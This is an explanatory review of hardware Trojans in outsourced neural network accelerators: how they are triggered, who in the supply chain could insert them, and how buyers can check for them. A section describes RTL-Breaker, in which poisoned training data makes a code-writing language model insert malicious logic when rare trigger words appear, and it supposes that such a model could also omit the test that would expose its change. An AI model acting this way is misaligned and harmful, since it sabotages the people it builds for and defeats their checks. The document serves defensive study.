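# Malicious third-party designs in outsourced neural network accelerators: the threat and how to check for it

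## How a trained network becomes a circuit, and where a Trojan fits

A neural network accelerator is a circuit built to run neural networks faster, or with less power, than a general-purpose processor can. Companies that want to put a trained network on its own chip often order the accelerator from an outside supplier to save money and time. The supplier may be a design house, a company that licenses ready-made circuit blocks (third-party IP), or the maker of a software tool that generates circuits. Any of them could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the design that ordinary use does not reveal. The buyer's chance of finding one depends heavily on which files the supplier provides. Knowing what the circuit computes and how those files are produced helps explain why.

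### What the circuit computes

Almost all the work in a neural network is multiplication and addition. Each unit of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies every one by a weight (a number that the network learned in training), adds up the products together with one more learned number, the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

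y_j = f(Σ_i W_ij · x_i + b)

where the x_i are the inputs, the W_ij the weights, b the bias and y_j the output of unit j. A common choice for f, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The outputs are the activations of that layer, and they serve as inputs to the next.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. In these layers, a small block of weights called a filter slides over the image and produces one activation at each position, forming a grid called a feature map. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, uses 5 by 5 filters, so each activation in the first layer takes 25 multiplications. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, which for LeNet-5 means one for each of the ten digits. The highest logit decides the answer. Sze and colleagues count 60,000 weights and 341,000 multiply-and-add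 operations per image for LeNet-5. ResNet-50, a much deeper image network, has 25.5 million weights and needs 3.9 billion operations per image.

The weights are fixed after training, before an accelerator runs the network. A feed-forward network passes data from the first layer to the last and keeps no values for the next image, so the same image always gives the same logits, whatever came before it. Recurrent networks are the exception because they store values between inputs. A faithful circuit for a feed-forward network also gives the same logits every time for the same image, but a circuit with a Trojan may not.

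### From model file to bitstream

Suppose a buyer has trained a LeNet-sized classifier that sorts small grey images into ten classes. The buyer sends the trained model to a design house, which returns a single file and no source code. The file is a bitstream, which configures an FPGA, a chip whose circuit its owner can change after manufacture. The buyer loads the bitstream onto a board, feeds in images and gets back their predicted classes.

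Odetola, Groves and Hasan (2019) describe in *2L-3W* how they turned LeNet into a circuit. They trained the network in Caffe, a deep learning framework, extracted the weights and biases from the model file, and rewrote every layer in C++. They then used a high-level synthesis tool, which translates C or C++ into a circuit description, and generated a bitstream for a small FPGA board from that description. The open-source program hls4ml now automates much of this work. As Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues describe in *hls4ml* (2025), it reads a trained model and assembles the C++ from prepared templates. According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026), its users can produce a deployable bitstream with a few lines of Python. As a result, a design can go from model to bitstream without anyone reading the files in between.

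Turning a trained network into a circuit usually involves quantisation, which replaces the floating-point numbers typically used in training with fixed-point numbers of only a few bits to make the circuit smaller and faster. With four binary places, for example, a weight of 0.7183 becomes 0.6875. The circuit's logits therefore differ slightly from the original model's, so a small mismatch is not a sign of tampering. Designers can round the weights of a finished network or train it with low-precision numbers from the start. Training this way allows fewer bits at the same accuracy, but if the design house does it, the buyer receives a network with new weights. Schulte and colleagues report that hls4ml can match a fully quantised model bit for bit, so a buyer who holds such a model can insist on identical results.

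Besides quantisation, merging layers can legitimately change the numbers. Many networks contain a rescaling step called batch normalisation, which hls4ml can merge into the layer before it. The merged layer has different weights but gives the same result as the two original steps, so a buyer who finds unfamiliar numbers in a design has not necessarily found anything wrong.

High-level synthesis produces RTL (register-transfer level) code, the source code of a digital circuit. An engineer can also write RTL directly, in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, which gives finer control but takes more time and skill. In the comparisons that Schulte and colleagues cite, the hls4ml designs sometimes beat the hand-written ones and at worst did about half as well. With high-level synthesis, a checker can also read the C++, in which the network's layers are still recognisable.

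The weights can end up in different places. For small, fast designs, hls4ml builds them straight into the arithmetic. The tools can then drop every multiplication by zero and replace others with shifts and additions. For example, the circuit can multiply by 5 by shifting the binary number two places to the left and adding the original. No memory cell then holds the 5, which exists only in the wiring. Schulte and colleagues built a classifier for handwritten digits this way that reached 97.7% accuracy and answered in 10 nanoseconds. It took up 0.56% of the logic cells of a large FPGA and used no memory blocks. Bigger designs keep the weights in memory blocks on the chip, and networks too big for that use separate memory chips. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) treats those chips as a separate weak point, since an attacker may reach them without touching the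 accelerator. Delivered weights are fairly simple to compare with the originals when they are stored in a table, but the comparison is hard when they are built into the logic.

Logic synthesis then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Next, placement and routing give every gate a position and every connection a path. The result is a bitstream for an FPGA or, for a custom chip, a layout that the factory works from.

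### What the buyer can read

Suppliers hand over designs at different stages of this route, and the industry has a name for each kind. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines soft IP as RTL source, firm IP as a netlist and hard IP as a layout. A bitstream is the FPGA's nearest equivalent to hard IP.

With source code, the buyer can read the design, simulate it, and carry out the remaining steps in-house. But reading is a limited safeguard, because a Trojan may take up only a few lines in a design of many thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Yasaei and colleagues consider manual review too slow and error-prone at that scale.

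A netlist contains every gate, but most of the structure that made the source intelligible is gone. Researchers call the result a "sea of gates". Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering and understanding netlists. Programs can group gates into registers and adders and recognise familiar blocks, but human experts still do most of the work of determining what the whole circuit does and whether it should be doing it. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues also criticise almost all the methods for assuming a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic when someone has reconstructed it from photographs of a chip. A buyer who gets the netlist directly from the supplier avoids these reconstruction errors.

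The buyer in the example has only a bitstream, and FPGA vendors typically do not disclose which bit controls which part of the chip. Researchers work it out by generating many small designs, changing one element at a time and comparing the files. How well this works depends on the chip. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes how researchers took the bitstream from an FPGA inside an iPhone 7 and converted it to a netlist automatically. The file was not encrypted, and an open-source project, IceStorm, had already documented the format for that chip family. But Karadağ and colleagues name IceStorm and a similar project, X-Ray, as the only usable public tools, and neither is complete. Several papers claim to have recovered a whole format but tested the claim only on tiny designs. Sometimes the file does not show whether an element is unused or in its default setting. A buyer who does recover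 the netlist still has to analyze its sea of gates.

A finished chip is even harder to examine. Analysts strip it layer by layer, which destroys it. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the gates from the pictures. Most of the published work that Karadağ and colleagues found concerns manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with the transistor generation that followed, and none with the newest. The older results also warrant caution. The survey team could reproduce the key findings of only seven of the 187 papers, largely because most of the others had published no tools or data.

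### Triggers and payloads

A hardware Trojan generally has two parts: a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. In the running example, the payload might raise the logit of a wrong class so that the circuit misclassifies an image. Other payloads leak data, slow the device down or drain its battery. The trigger hides the Trojan, because a condition that almost never occurs will almost certainly not occur during testing. According to *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an infected device can still pass a normal functional test. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active. Lee and colleagues find these rare, since routine tests would probably expose them, and the published exceptions limit the harm to certain images.

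For a buyer, the most useful thing to know about a trigger may be what it depends on. Some triggers depend only on the current input, so a particular image, or a particular value inside the network, sets off the payload. The buyer can't test every image, because even a 28-by-28 picture with 256 shades of grey allows 256^784 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. But if the buyer does test an image that sets off the Trojan, the circuit gives the wrong answer every time it processes that image, and a comparison with the original network shows the error.

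Other triggers depend on the accelerator's history. A Trojan may need a certain sequence of unusual images, or its trigger may not depend on the images at all. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) gives the simplest example, a counter started by the reset signal. If the buyer tests ten thousand images and the counter runs for longer than the test, all ten thousand answers will be right, but the same images may give wrong answers a month later. Choosing better test images does not help, because the test would have to run longer than the counter.

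This has a weakness for the attacker. A feed-forward network always produces the same output for the same image, whatever inputs came before, so a circuit that produces two different outputs for the same image is not a faithful copy. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* calls an accelerator "non-interfering" if its result for one input does not depend on any earlier or later input. Most image classifiers should meet this definition.

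Circuit engineers make a similar but not identical distinction. They call a trigger combinational if it depends only on the signals present at one moment, and sequential if it contains memory. However, an accelerator may take in a single image over many clock cycles. One hls4ml classifier for photographs of house numbers needs about 1,030 cycles per image. A trigger that recognises a pattern spread across that image may need memory, which makes it sequential even though it depends only on the current image. The buyer's main concern is whether anything carries over from one image to the next.

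### Bugs, backdoored models and later faults

Wrong answers can also come from honest mistakes in turning a network into a circuit, such as rewriting a layer incorrectly in C++ or allowing too few bits for a sum, which then overflows. Odetola and colleagues developed their method to catch such errors by comparing the output of every layer in software, in simulation and on the board. Many bugs show up on ordinary images because nobody has tried to hide them. Others do not, and then the design alone may not show whether the fault was deliberate. An adder that overflows on one rare input looks the same whether an engineer chose its width carelessly or maliciously. A Trojan is intentional by definition, but the buyer does not need to prove intent to refuse the delivery.

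A backdoor can also be in the model alone. Someone may have trained the network, or altered its weights, so that a certain mark in an image produces a certain answer. Lee and colleagues call these backdoors neural trojans and distinguish them from hardware trojans. A circuit that implements such a model faithfully will reproduce the backdoor, so the accelerator will match the model when the two are compared. The comparison is useful only if the buyer has reason to trust the model, as a buyer who trained it in-house and kept a copy might.

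Finally, an attacker may leave the design unchanged and disturb the device while it is in use. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that flip bits in memory, glitch the clock or power supply, or aim a laser at the chip. In one study they review, 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips in the weights were enough to make a network no better than guessing. In another, an attacker flipped about 20 bits in a memory chip within 100 seconds. Inspecting the bitstream before acceptance would not detect either attack, because the design was sound when it arrived.

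## Why accelerator design is outsourced, and who could tamper with it

Many companies can train a neural network but cannot design an accelerator, which takes different skills. *SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021) gives short time-to-market as the reason these companies often outsource the design. *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) adds production cost and access to the latest techniques. Neither paper supports these reasons with figures, and both deal with small FPGA designs like the one in the running example, for which public figures are hard to find. Better evidence exists for the chip industry as a whole and for the largest AI companies, whose suppliers disclose some of their contracts.

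### Time, skill and the cost of verification

Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026). A company that has to hire a chip team first will wait longer, and by then it may want to run a different network. An FPGA design is quicker because there is no chip to manufacture, but someone still has to write it and check it.

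Mistakes in a custom chip are expensive to fix after tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. They have to correct the layout and pay for another production run, called a respin. First-silicon success, which means the first run is good enough for production, has become rare. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, reports rates of 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. The latest figure, in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), is 5%.

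All four numbers come from surveys that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip design software, runs with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) summarises the newest round, which had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Processor and AI accelerator projects are heavily represented. In 2024 the organisers changed how they recruit participants, so part of the earlier decline may reflect a different mix of respondents. The last two rounds used the same approach, which makes the drop from 14.4% to 5% more credible. Siemens EDA also sells tools that are supposed to solve the problem, although its chief scientist for verification, Harry Foster, is careful not to blame the decline on any single cause.

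Verification, which means checking that a design does what its specification requires, takes up about half of project time in the 2026 survey. Most projects are behind schedule, and Sigasi notes that 75% of custom chip projects already were in the 2024 survey. A buyer can avoid a lot of this work by ordering a design that the supplier has already verified. Repeating the supplier's verification would give up much of that saving, so it is tempting to accept the supplier's own test results.

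Skilled staff are also scarce. A Siemens EDA executive told Flaherty that the skilled workforce can meet only 20% of demand. He was launching a product that automates verification and did not explain the figure, so it is better read as a sign of a shortage than as a measurement. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline up to 2024 was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy finished chips and now design their own, such as car makers and cloud providers. Companies new to chip design therefore have good reason to hire an experienced design house.

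### Reused and licensed blocks

The other way to save time is to write less of the design. Engineers build chips largely from existing blocks, some reused from their own company's earlier projects and some licensed from other companies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler*, which covers the 2020 survey, projects that spend very little time on verification typically combine blocks that have already been verified.

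Data on how much of a chip's design comes from third parties are old, and the share may well be different today. In IC Manage's *IP Reuse Design & Verification Report* (2013), 372 engineers and managers expected 68% of their design content, excluding memory, to be reused. Slightly more than a third of the reused content, or nearly a quarter of the whole design, came from third parties.

*Semiconductor Intellectual Property Research Report 2026-2035* (2026), a commercial market report, values the market for licensed chip designs at $7.97 billion in 2025 and forecasts $13.54 billion for 2030. Semiconductor Engineering's *EDA And IP Numbers Up Again, But Numbers Are More Nuanced* reports that one group of licensing companies, dominated by the processor designer Arm, took in $1.413 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 24.7% more than a year earlier. These totals cover licensed designs of every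 kind, and the share for neural network accelerators is not known.

Much of what an accelerator designer licenses may have nothing to do with neural networks. SemiWiki attributes the market's strength in 2024 to interface blocks for high-performance computing and processor blocks for smartphones. An accelerator also needs interfaces to take in images and send out logits. A buyer who inspects only the multipliers and adders would miss a Trojan in the block that moves data to and from memory.

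### Custom AI chips and the companies behind them

Even the richest AI companies use outside help to make their chips. At least three outside companies have physical or design access to OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which runs language models that are already trained. According to OpenAI (2026), its own engineers designed the chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also credits OpenAI with the core design. Fortune (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chip.

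OpenAI says that it took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put it at about 16 months, counting from the first hiring for the team. Even 16 months is fast. Tom's Hardware explains the speed partly by Broadcom's reuse of its own logic across different customers' chips and partly by OpenAI's use of AI in the design. A reused block that many customers run gets more testing than a new one, so errors are more likely to be found. But if someone hides a Trojan in it, the Trojan reaches all of those customers at once.

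Google has used outside designers for its TPUs (tensor processing units) for years and now spreads the work among several. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a regulatory filing from April, announced a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of the TPU. In July, Google also signed an agreement with Marvell that covers accelerators for running trained models as well as memory, storage and network controllers, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). The deal lets Google acquire Marvell shares in stages, one for every $500 million in revenue it generates for Marvell, up to $120 billion. TechNode (2025) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek would take over part of the TPU design work. None of the three companies had commented at the time.

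Meta and Broadcom are jointly developing several generations of Meta's MTIA accelerator. According to Meta (2026), Broadcom's part of the work covers chip design, packaging and networking, and the chips build on a Broadcom platform for custom accelerators. Broadcom thus helps develop chips for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Other companies also depend on these chips. Anthropic, for example, plans to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, although the filing makes this conditional on Anthropic's commercial success.

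Unlike the buyer in the running example, these buyers employ their own chip engineers, who can at least take part in the design. Their chips are also programmable. OpenAI, for example, has run both its own models and other developers' models on Jalapeño. The weights are loaded as data after the chip is built, so the supplier does not need to see them. In the running example, by contrast, the buyer hands over the entire trained network and gets back a circuit made only for that network. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes in its announcement how it checks a partner's work for tampering.

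### Who can see and change what

*Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes seven settings for an attack: the in-house design team, the vendor of a licensed block, the design tools, manufacture, testing, distribution, and FPGAs, which it treats separately. An in-house team can also carry out an attack, so keeping the work inside the company does not remove the risk. For a neural network, an attack could also come through the supplier of the model or the language models that now write some of the RTL. The table lists what the main suppliers can normally access.

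| Supplier | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a licensed block | Its own block; usually nothing about the buyer's network | Everything inside the block, including what it does with data passing through |
| Design house | The model, any test images the buyer provides, and every design file | Any part of the circuit, and the weights if it quantises or retrains the network |
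| Author of a design tool or generator | Nothing of the buyer's if the tool runs offline; the tool itself processes the whole design | Every file that the tool writes, for every customer |
| Model provider | The network's structure and weights, and the training data if it did the training | Structure and weights, but not the circuit |
| Foundry | For a custom chip, the full layout with any weights built into it; for an FPGA, only the blank chip | The physical chip |
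| Language model that writes RTL | The prompts and files that engineers give it | The code it produces, until someone edits it |

The design house has by far the most access, and it can also take on other roles in the table. If it retrains the network during quantisation, for example, it also becomes the model provider. It may license blocks from companies the buyer has never heard of, and the contract determines whether it has to name them.

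A tool author can harm a buyer without knowing that the buyer exists. If someone altered one of hls4ml's C++ templates, for example, every network that used the template would contain the change, even if the network's designers were honest. The files would look normal to the design house because they would look the same every time. Open source helps somewhat, since outsiders can read the templates and compare copies. With a closed tool, the buyer mostly has to trust its maker.

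How precisely a foundry can target an attack depends on the kind of chip. A foundry making a custom accelerator works from the finished layout, so it can study the circuit before deciding what to change. FPGAs, however, are made and shipped before the buyer's design exists. The foundry doesn't know which part of the chip will hold the first convolutional layer, or even whether the chip will run a neural network, so it would have difficulty attacking a particular network. It could still tamper with features that every design depends on, such as the port for loading the bitstream.

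Testing and distribution come late in the process. Someone who intercepts a board on its way to the buyer can replace the bitstream without the supplier's help. Even a careful examination of the supplier's design files would then find nothing wrong, because the board would no longer contain that design.

### Language models that write RTL

An engineer can now describe a circuit in English and have a language model write the Verilog. An attacker could compromise the design by tampering with the model's training data or by offering an altered model for others to use.

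*RTL-Breaker* (2024) introduced this attack. The researchers poisoned the training data so that the model writes ordinary code unless a request contains certain rare trigger words, which make it insert a malicious change. Unlike a hardware Trojan's trigger, these words act only once, while somebody is designing the circuit, and the flaw then stays in the design. The flaw can be active all the time, or it can be a Trojan with its own trigger.

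The poisoned code passed VerilogEval, a standard tool that checks whether generated designs are correct in syntax and function. According to *RTL-Breaker*, such checks are inadequate for certain payloads, and existing evaluation tools do not account for rare trigger words. The researchers chose their trigger words so that simple searches for unusual terms in the training data would miss them. The attack worked on models they had poisoned themselves, but the results do not measure how likely it is that a model already in use is poisoned. *RTLGuard* (2026) proposes a lightweight defence for such poisoned models, in which a "teacher" model guides a "student".

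RTL written by a language model is still readable. A Trojan in it is no better hidden than one written by a person, and the same checks apply. But the code may be reviewed less carefully, because an engineer who did not write it may understand it less well, and a design house under time pressure may treat a passed test as sufficient. The buyer may not know that a language model was involved.

AI is increasingly likely to be involved in chip design. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the verification cycle and helped to optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) also reports that 82.8% of survey participants use AI or machine learning in verification beyond the pilot stage, though only 9.0% call it broadly integrated.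 Writing tests is among the most common uses. If the same language model writes both a circuit and its tests, a poisoned model could leave out the test that would expose what it added to the circuit. Buyers who ask about the use of AI should therefore ask about both design and testing.

### How much the attacker knows

An attacker can have access to a design file without knowing much about the neural network. A foundry, for example, may hold the whole layout and not know what the images show. An attacker's knowledge limits which Trojans can work, so it is useful for a buyer to distinguish three levels of knowledge.

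At the highest level, the attacker knows the full network, including all layers and weights, and has sample images. The design house in the running example is in this position. It can run the network, choose which wrong class the attack should produce, and confirm beforehand that ordinary images are still classified correctly. Most published attacks assume this level of knowledge. Odetola and colleagues compare seven earlier attacks and list all of them as needing the complete architecture. Two also alter the weights, which a buyer with a copy of the original weights has a fair chance of noticing.

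At the middle level, the attacker knows part of the network. The buyer splits the network into pieces, keeps the first and last layers, and sends out only the layers in between. The supplier receives feature maps instead of images, never sees class labels, and builds a circuit that outputs feature maps instead of logits. Odetola and Hasan studied this arrangement with one supplier, and the *FeSHI* paper extends it to several suppliers, each building a different piece for a separate FPGA.

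Such a supplier still has to make sure that its piece works, so the buyer sends it a validation set. In the *FeSHI* set-up, this set contains the feature maps that go into the outsourced layers and the ones that should come out. The supplier can run the inputs through its circuit, record the values at every layer in between, and see which values are rare enough to use for a trigger. Sending fewer examples may give little protection. In a small test on LeNet, Odetola and colleagues found that the range of values in one layer differed by only 2.73% between 50 images and 100, though this is one layer of one simple network.

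Both papers demonstrate working Trojans under these restrictions, so withholding layers does not stop a supplier from causing wrong answers. But a supplier without the last layer cannot see how its change affects the final classification and will find it hard to steer an image towards a chosen class. To withhold the first and last layers, the buyer has to build them in-house or pay a second, trusted company to do it. That may defeat the purpose of outsourcing for a buyer that has no hardware engineers.

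A buyer who sends a complete model file to a design house gives it full access to the architecture, and there is little reason to split up a single-chip design for a small network. Odetola and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify their scenario by saying that full access is impossible in the real world. Buyers should assume that their supplier knows everything about the model unless they have deliberately restricted its access.

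At the lowest level, the attacker knows nothing specific about the network and is typically the vendor of a memory controller or the author of a general design tool. Such attackers cannot choose a meaningful image as a trigger or a wrong class that would benefit them, but they can still use a trigger unrelated to the network, such as a counter that starts at reset, and a payload that would damage any computation. Odetola and Hasan list one earlier attack, which works through the accelerator's memory, as not requiring the full architecture. Keeping the model secret is therefore of limited use against suppliers of general-purpose parts.

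### Cases and allegations

Almost everything known about Trojans in neural accelerators comes from researchers who built the Trojans themselves. Accusations against real products are rare, and the two best-known relevant ones remain disputed.

The older case concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel marketed for its security. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in it. They had extracted an undocumented key by analysing tiny variations in the chip's power use. They said an attacker with this key could get around the chip's protections, read out the customer's design and alter it. The researchers attributed the feature to Actel's own design, though some press reports blamed Chinese manufacturers.

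Microsemi, which had taken over Actel, denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass a customer's security. It said the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. It also said nobody could use this facility on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode, and that the highest security setting blocked it altogether. Microsemi complained that the researchers had not given it the details it needed to check their claims.

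Both sides thus accepted that the chip contained a privileged test facility, but they disagreed about its purpose and about whether customers could disable it. The physical evidence could not settle its purpose, since the same circuitry can serve as a test function or a backdoor. Whether customers could disable it matters more to a buyer. The case does not show that an outside supplier inserted a Trojan into someone else's design, and it did not involve neural networks.

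The newer allegation concerns AI hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI processor Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer repeated the denial and argued against building "kill switches" into chips.

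The regulator published no circuit analysis or other technical proof with its summons, and the dispute arose during a trade conflict over these chips. Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the charge, and outside buyers cannot verify its denial. The allegation is unproven on the public evidence. It also involves a different threat from the running example, in which a contractor sabotages one customer's design. Here, a chip maker would be adding remote control to a standard product, possibly on a government's orders.

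There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware Trojan in a deployed neural accelerator. But tampering with a commercial product is possible. Xue and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers weakened the encryption of a high-security USB stick by changing its FPGA configuration.

How reassuring the lack of cases is depends on how likely anyone would be to find a Trojan and make it public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 accelerator designs are in use. Let p be the share that contains a Trojan and d the chance that someone discovers and publicly confirms a given one. If the cases are independent, the probability of no confirmed case among the 1,000 is

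(1 − p·d)^1000

and this falls below 5% once p·d exceeds about 0.003. With d at 50%, a clean record would make it unlikely that more than 0.6% of the designs contain a Trojan. With d at 1%, the same record would be compatible with a share of up to 30%. Nobody knows the true value of d, and the calculation does not suggest that 30% is realistic.

There are good reasons to think d is low. Few buyers look inside the chips they receive, and there are almost no published methods for taking apart the newest ones. A Trojan that has not yet activated causes no incident to investigate. When one does activate, it may misclassify an image, which the buyer would probably blame on the network, since networks make mistakes even without tampering. And a company that did find a Trojan might prefer to settle the matter quietly with its supplier.

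But p may also be low. An attacker who wants a company's data can often get it by attacking its software or its staff, without corrupting a chip design months in advance. A design house caught corrupting a design would probably lose its business. The absence of reported cases is most informative about crude Trojans, which spoil many answers soon after installation. Customers would notice those quickly, so if they were common, somebody would very likely have reported one by now.

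## Trojans in the circuitry that runs the network

A supplier can make an accelerator give wrong answers without changing any weights, so a buyer who compares the weights in the design with the originals will find that they match. The Trojan is in the surrounding circuitry, which could be the circuits that compute a layer, the block that moves data to and from memory, or the last stage, which outputs the logits. Other attacks overwrite weights inside the chip or, as in *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), split a backdoor between the model and the hardware. Those attacks involve the parameters and need different checks.

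Researchers usually judge how well hidden a Trojan is by its overhead, the extra circuitry it needs. On an FPGA, they count look-up tables (small configurable logic cells), flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) and memory blocks, and publish the overhead as a percentage increase over a clean version of the same design. A buyer who receives a single bitstream has no clean version to compare it with, so even a fairly large overhead can go unnoticed.

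### The first published attack

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* opened this line of research in 2018. In it, Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao assume an attacker at a foundry or at the vendor of a licensed block. The attacker can see the architecture and all the weights but has no training or test images. The attacker chooses one image as the trigger and calculates the values the network produces for it at a certain layer. When those values appear, the Trojan changes the outputs of a few neurons (single units of the network) in the next layer, and the error spreads through the later layers and produces a wrong answer.

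Clements and Lao tried this on two seven-layer networks. One classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Between 95% and 100% of the trigger images produced the intended error, depending on the layer and the type of attack. The predictions for ordinary test images did not change, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

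The paper's best-known number needs a correction. According to the abstract, altering 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of a digit-recognition network is enough to make it assign the trigger image to a chosen class. In the detailed results, altering 0.03% was enough for the easier task of causing any wrong answer, but forcing a chosen class took 0.39%. The layer has 5,880 neurons, so these percentages are about 2 and 23 neurons.

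Neither figure gives the size of the Trojan circuit, because Clements and Lao simulated the attack in software and did not build or measure the hardware. The Trojan also needs logic to recognise the trigger values, and this could easily be larger than the logic that alters the outputs. In many accelerators one multiplier serves many neurons in turn, so a count of neurons does not translate into a count of gates. Clements and Lao expected that measurements of power use and similar signals would miss such a small change, but did not test this.

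An inspector with the netlist could look for logic that compares a layer's values with fixed numbers and for switches that can replace its outputs. These are not suspicious in themselves, because ReLU needs them too, but ReLU compares with zero, so a comparison with some arbitrary constant is harder to explain. The attacker must also alter more neurons to use a trigger image that looks natural. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, such images required almost nine times as many altered neurons as random ones.

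### The memory controller

Clements and Lao's attacker has to know the whole network, but *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who knows almost nothing about it. This attacker never sees the model or the design tools and supplies only the memory controller, the block that passes data between the accelerator and a separate memory chip. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the attack so that it can also make the network assign images to a class the attacker chooses.

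Large networks do not fit on the chip, so weights, feature maps and input images all pass through the controller. The images are only about 1% of the traffic, so the Trojan first has to find them. It follows the pattern of reads and writes until it can tell where one run of the network ends and the next image begins. It then checks the image for a repeating geometric pattern of a kind that natural photographs rarely show. If it finds one, the payload starts. In the 2019 version, the payload sets part of the feature maps to zero on their way to memory. The 2020 version can instead replace the incoming image with one that contains a small patch designed to make many different networks output the same class.

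The trigger still worked in at least 89% of the tests after the researchers had cropped, rotated or blurred the image. An attacker may therefore be able to activate the Trojan by showing the pattern to the device's camera, without feeding a file into the device.

Ordinary images rarely activate this Trojan, so testing with them is a poor way to find it. Hu and colleagues tested the trigger on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. About 2 in every 10,000, or roughly 250, activated a simple version of the trigger. None activated a version with a second check, and no MNIST or CIFAR-10 images activated either version.

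Once the payload was active, setting 30% of the values in the convolutional layers to zero cut the accuracy of ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, by 95%. The patches sent more than 80% of images to the chosen class on the four networks used to design them, and more than 60% on four others.

The conclusion of the 2020 paper says the Trojan takes up 0.00065% of the area of an accelerator the size of Google's first TPU. The same Trojan takes up 0.24% of the memory controller, and the simpler 2019 version took up 0.088%. The share of the controller is more useful to a buyer who inspects a licensed controller on its own, but it is a rough figure because Zhao and colleagues calculated the areas of the Trojan and the controller with different tools and for different manufacturing processes. They implemented the Trojan as a circuit only to measure its area and emulated its effects in software, so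 no chip has run the complete attack.

In the netlist, the clearest sign of the Trojan would be logic that examines the contents of the data. A memory controller needs to count and reorder requests, but it has little need to compare the pixels in one request with those in another. The Trojan also shows in the device's behaviour, because its payload stays on for a set period after the trigger and ordinary images that arrive in that period get wrong answers too. Zhao and colleagues considered hiding the pattern of memory accesses from the controller, which would stop the Trojan from finding the images, but rejected the idea because the known method adds far too much memory traffic for an accelerator.

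The buyer with the LeNet-sized classifier is partly protected. If the weights and feature maps stay on the chip, a Trojan in the memory controller cannot corrupt them. It would still have access to the incoming images, which would be easier to pick out because little else passes through the controller.

### Arithmetic inside a layer

Later attacks again targeted the layers, but assumed an attacker who knows less than Clements and Lao's. In Odetola and Hasan's attack, the supplier receives only the middle of the network. The Trojan monitors one position in a feature map and triggers when the value there falls in a range that was rare in the validation data. The layer then applies its weights in the wrong order. Pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps and have no weights, put their outputs in the wrong order instead. The weights keep their correct values, so a check of the stored weights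 passes. In a small trial, shuffling one layer's weights changed 72% of its outputs by more than 95%.

They then ran five sets of 200 images through their designs. With the Trojan in the first layer, each set contained between 5 and 9 images that triggered it, or 2.5% to 4.5%. The paper calls this "completely random", but the trigger depends only on the image, so the same image should set it off every time. That helps the buyer. If a share q of ordinary images triggers a Trojan, the chance that a test with n such images includes at least one of them is

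1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 2.5%, 120 images are enough for a chance of just over 95%.

A buyer who checks only accuracy might miss the Trojan. Odetola and Hasan counted how often it triggered but did not report the network's accuracy afterwards. Even if every triggered image were misclassified, accuracy would fall by at most 4.5 percentage points, and a buyer who expects some loss from quantisation might accept that. Comparing the logits or feature maps image by image would make the Trojan much easier to detect, because shuffled weights change most of the numbers by far more than rounding does.

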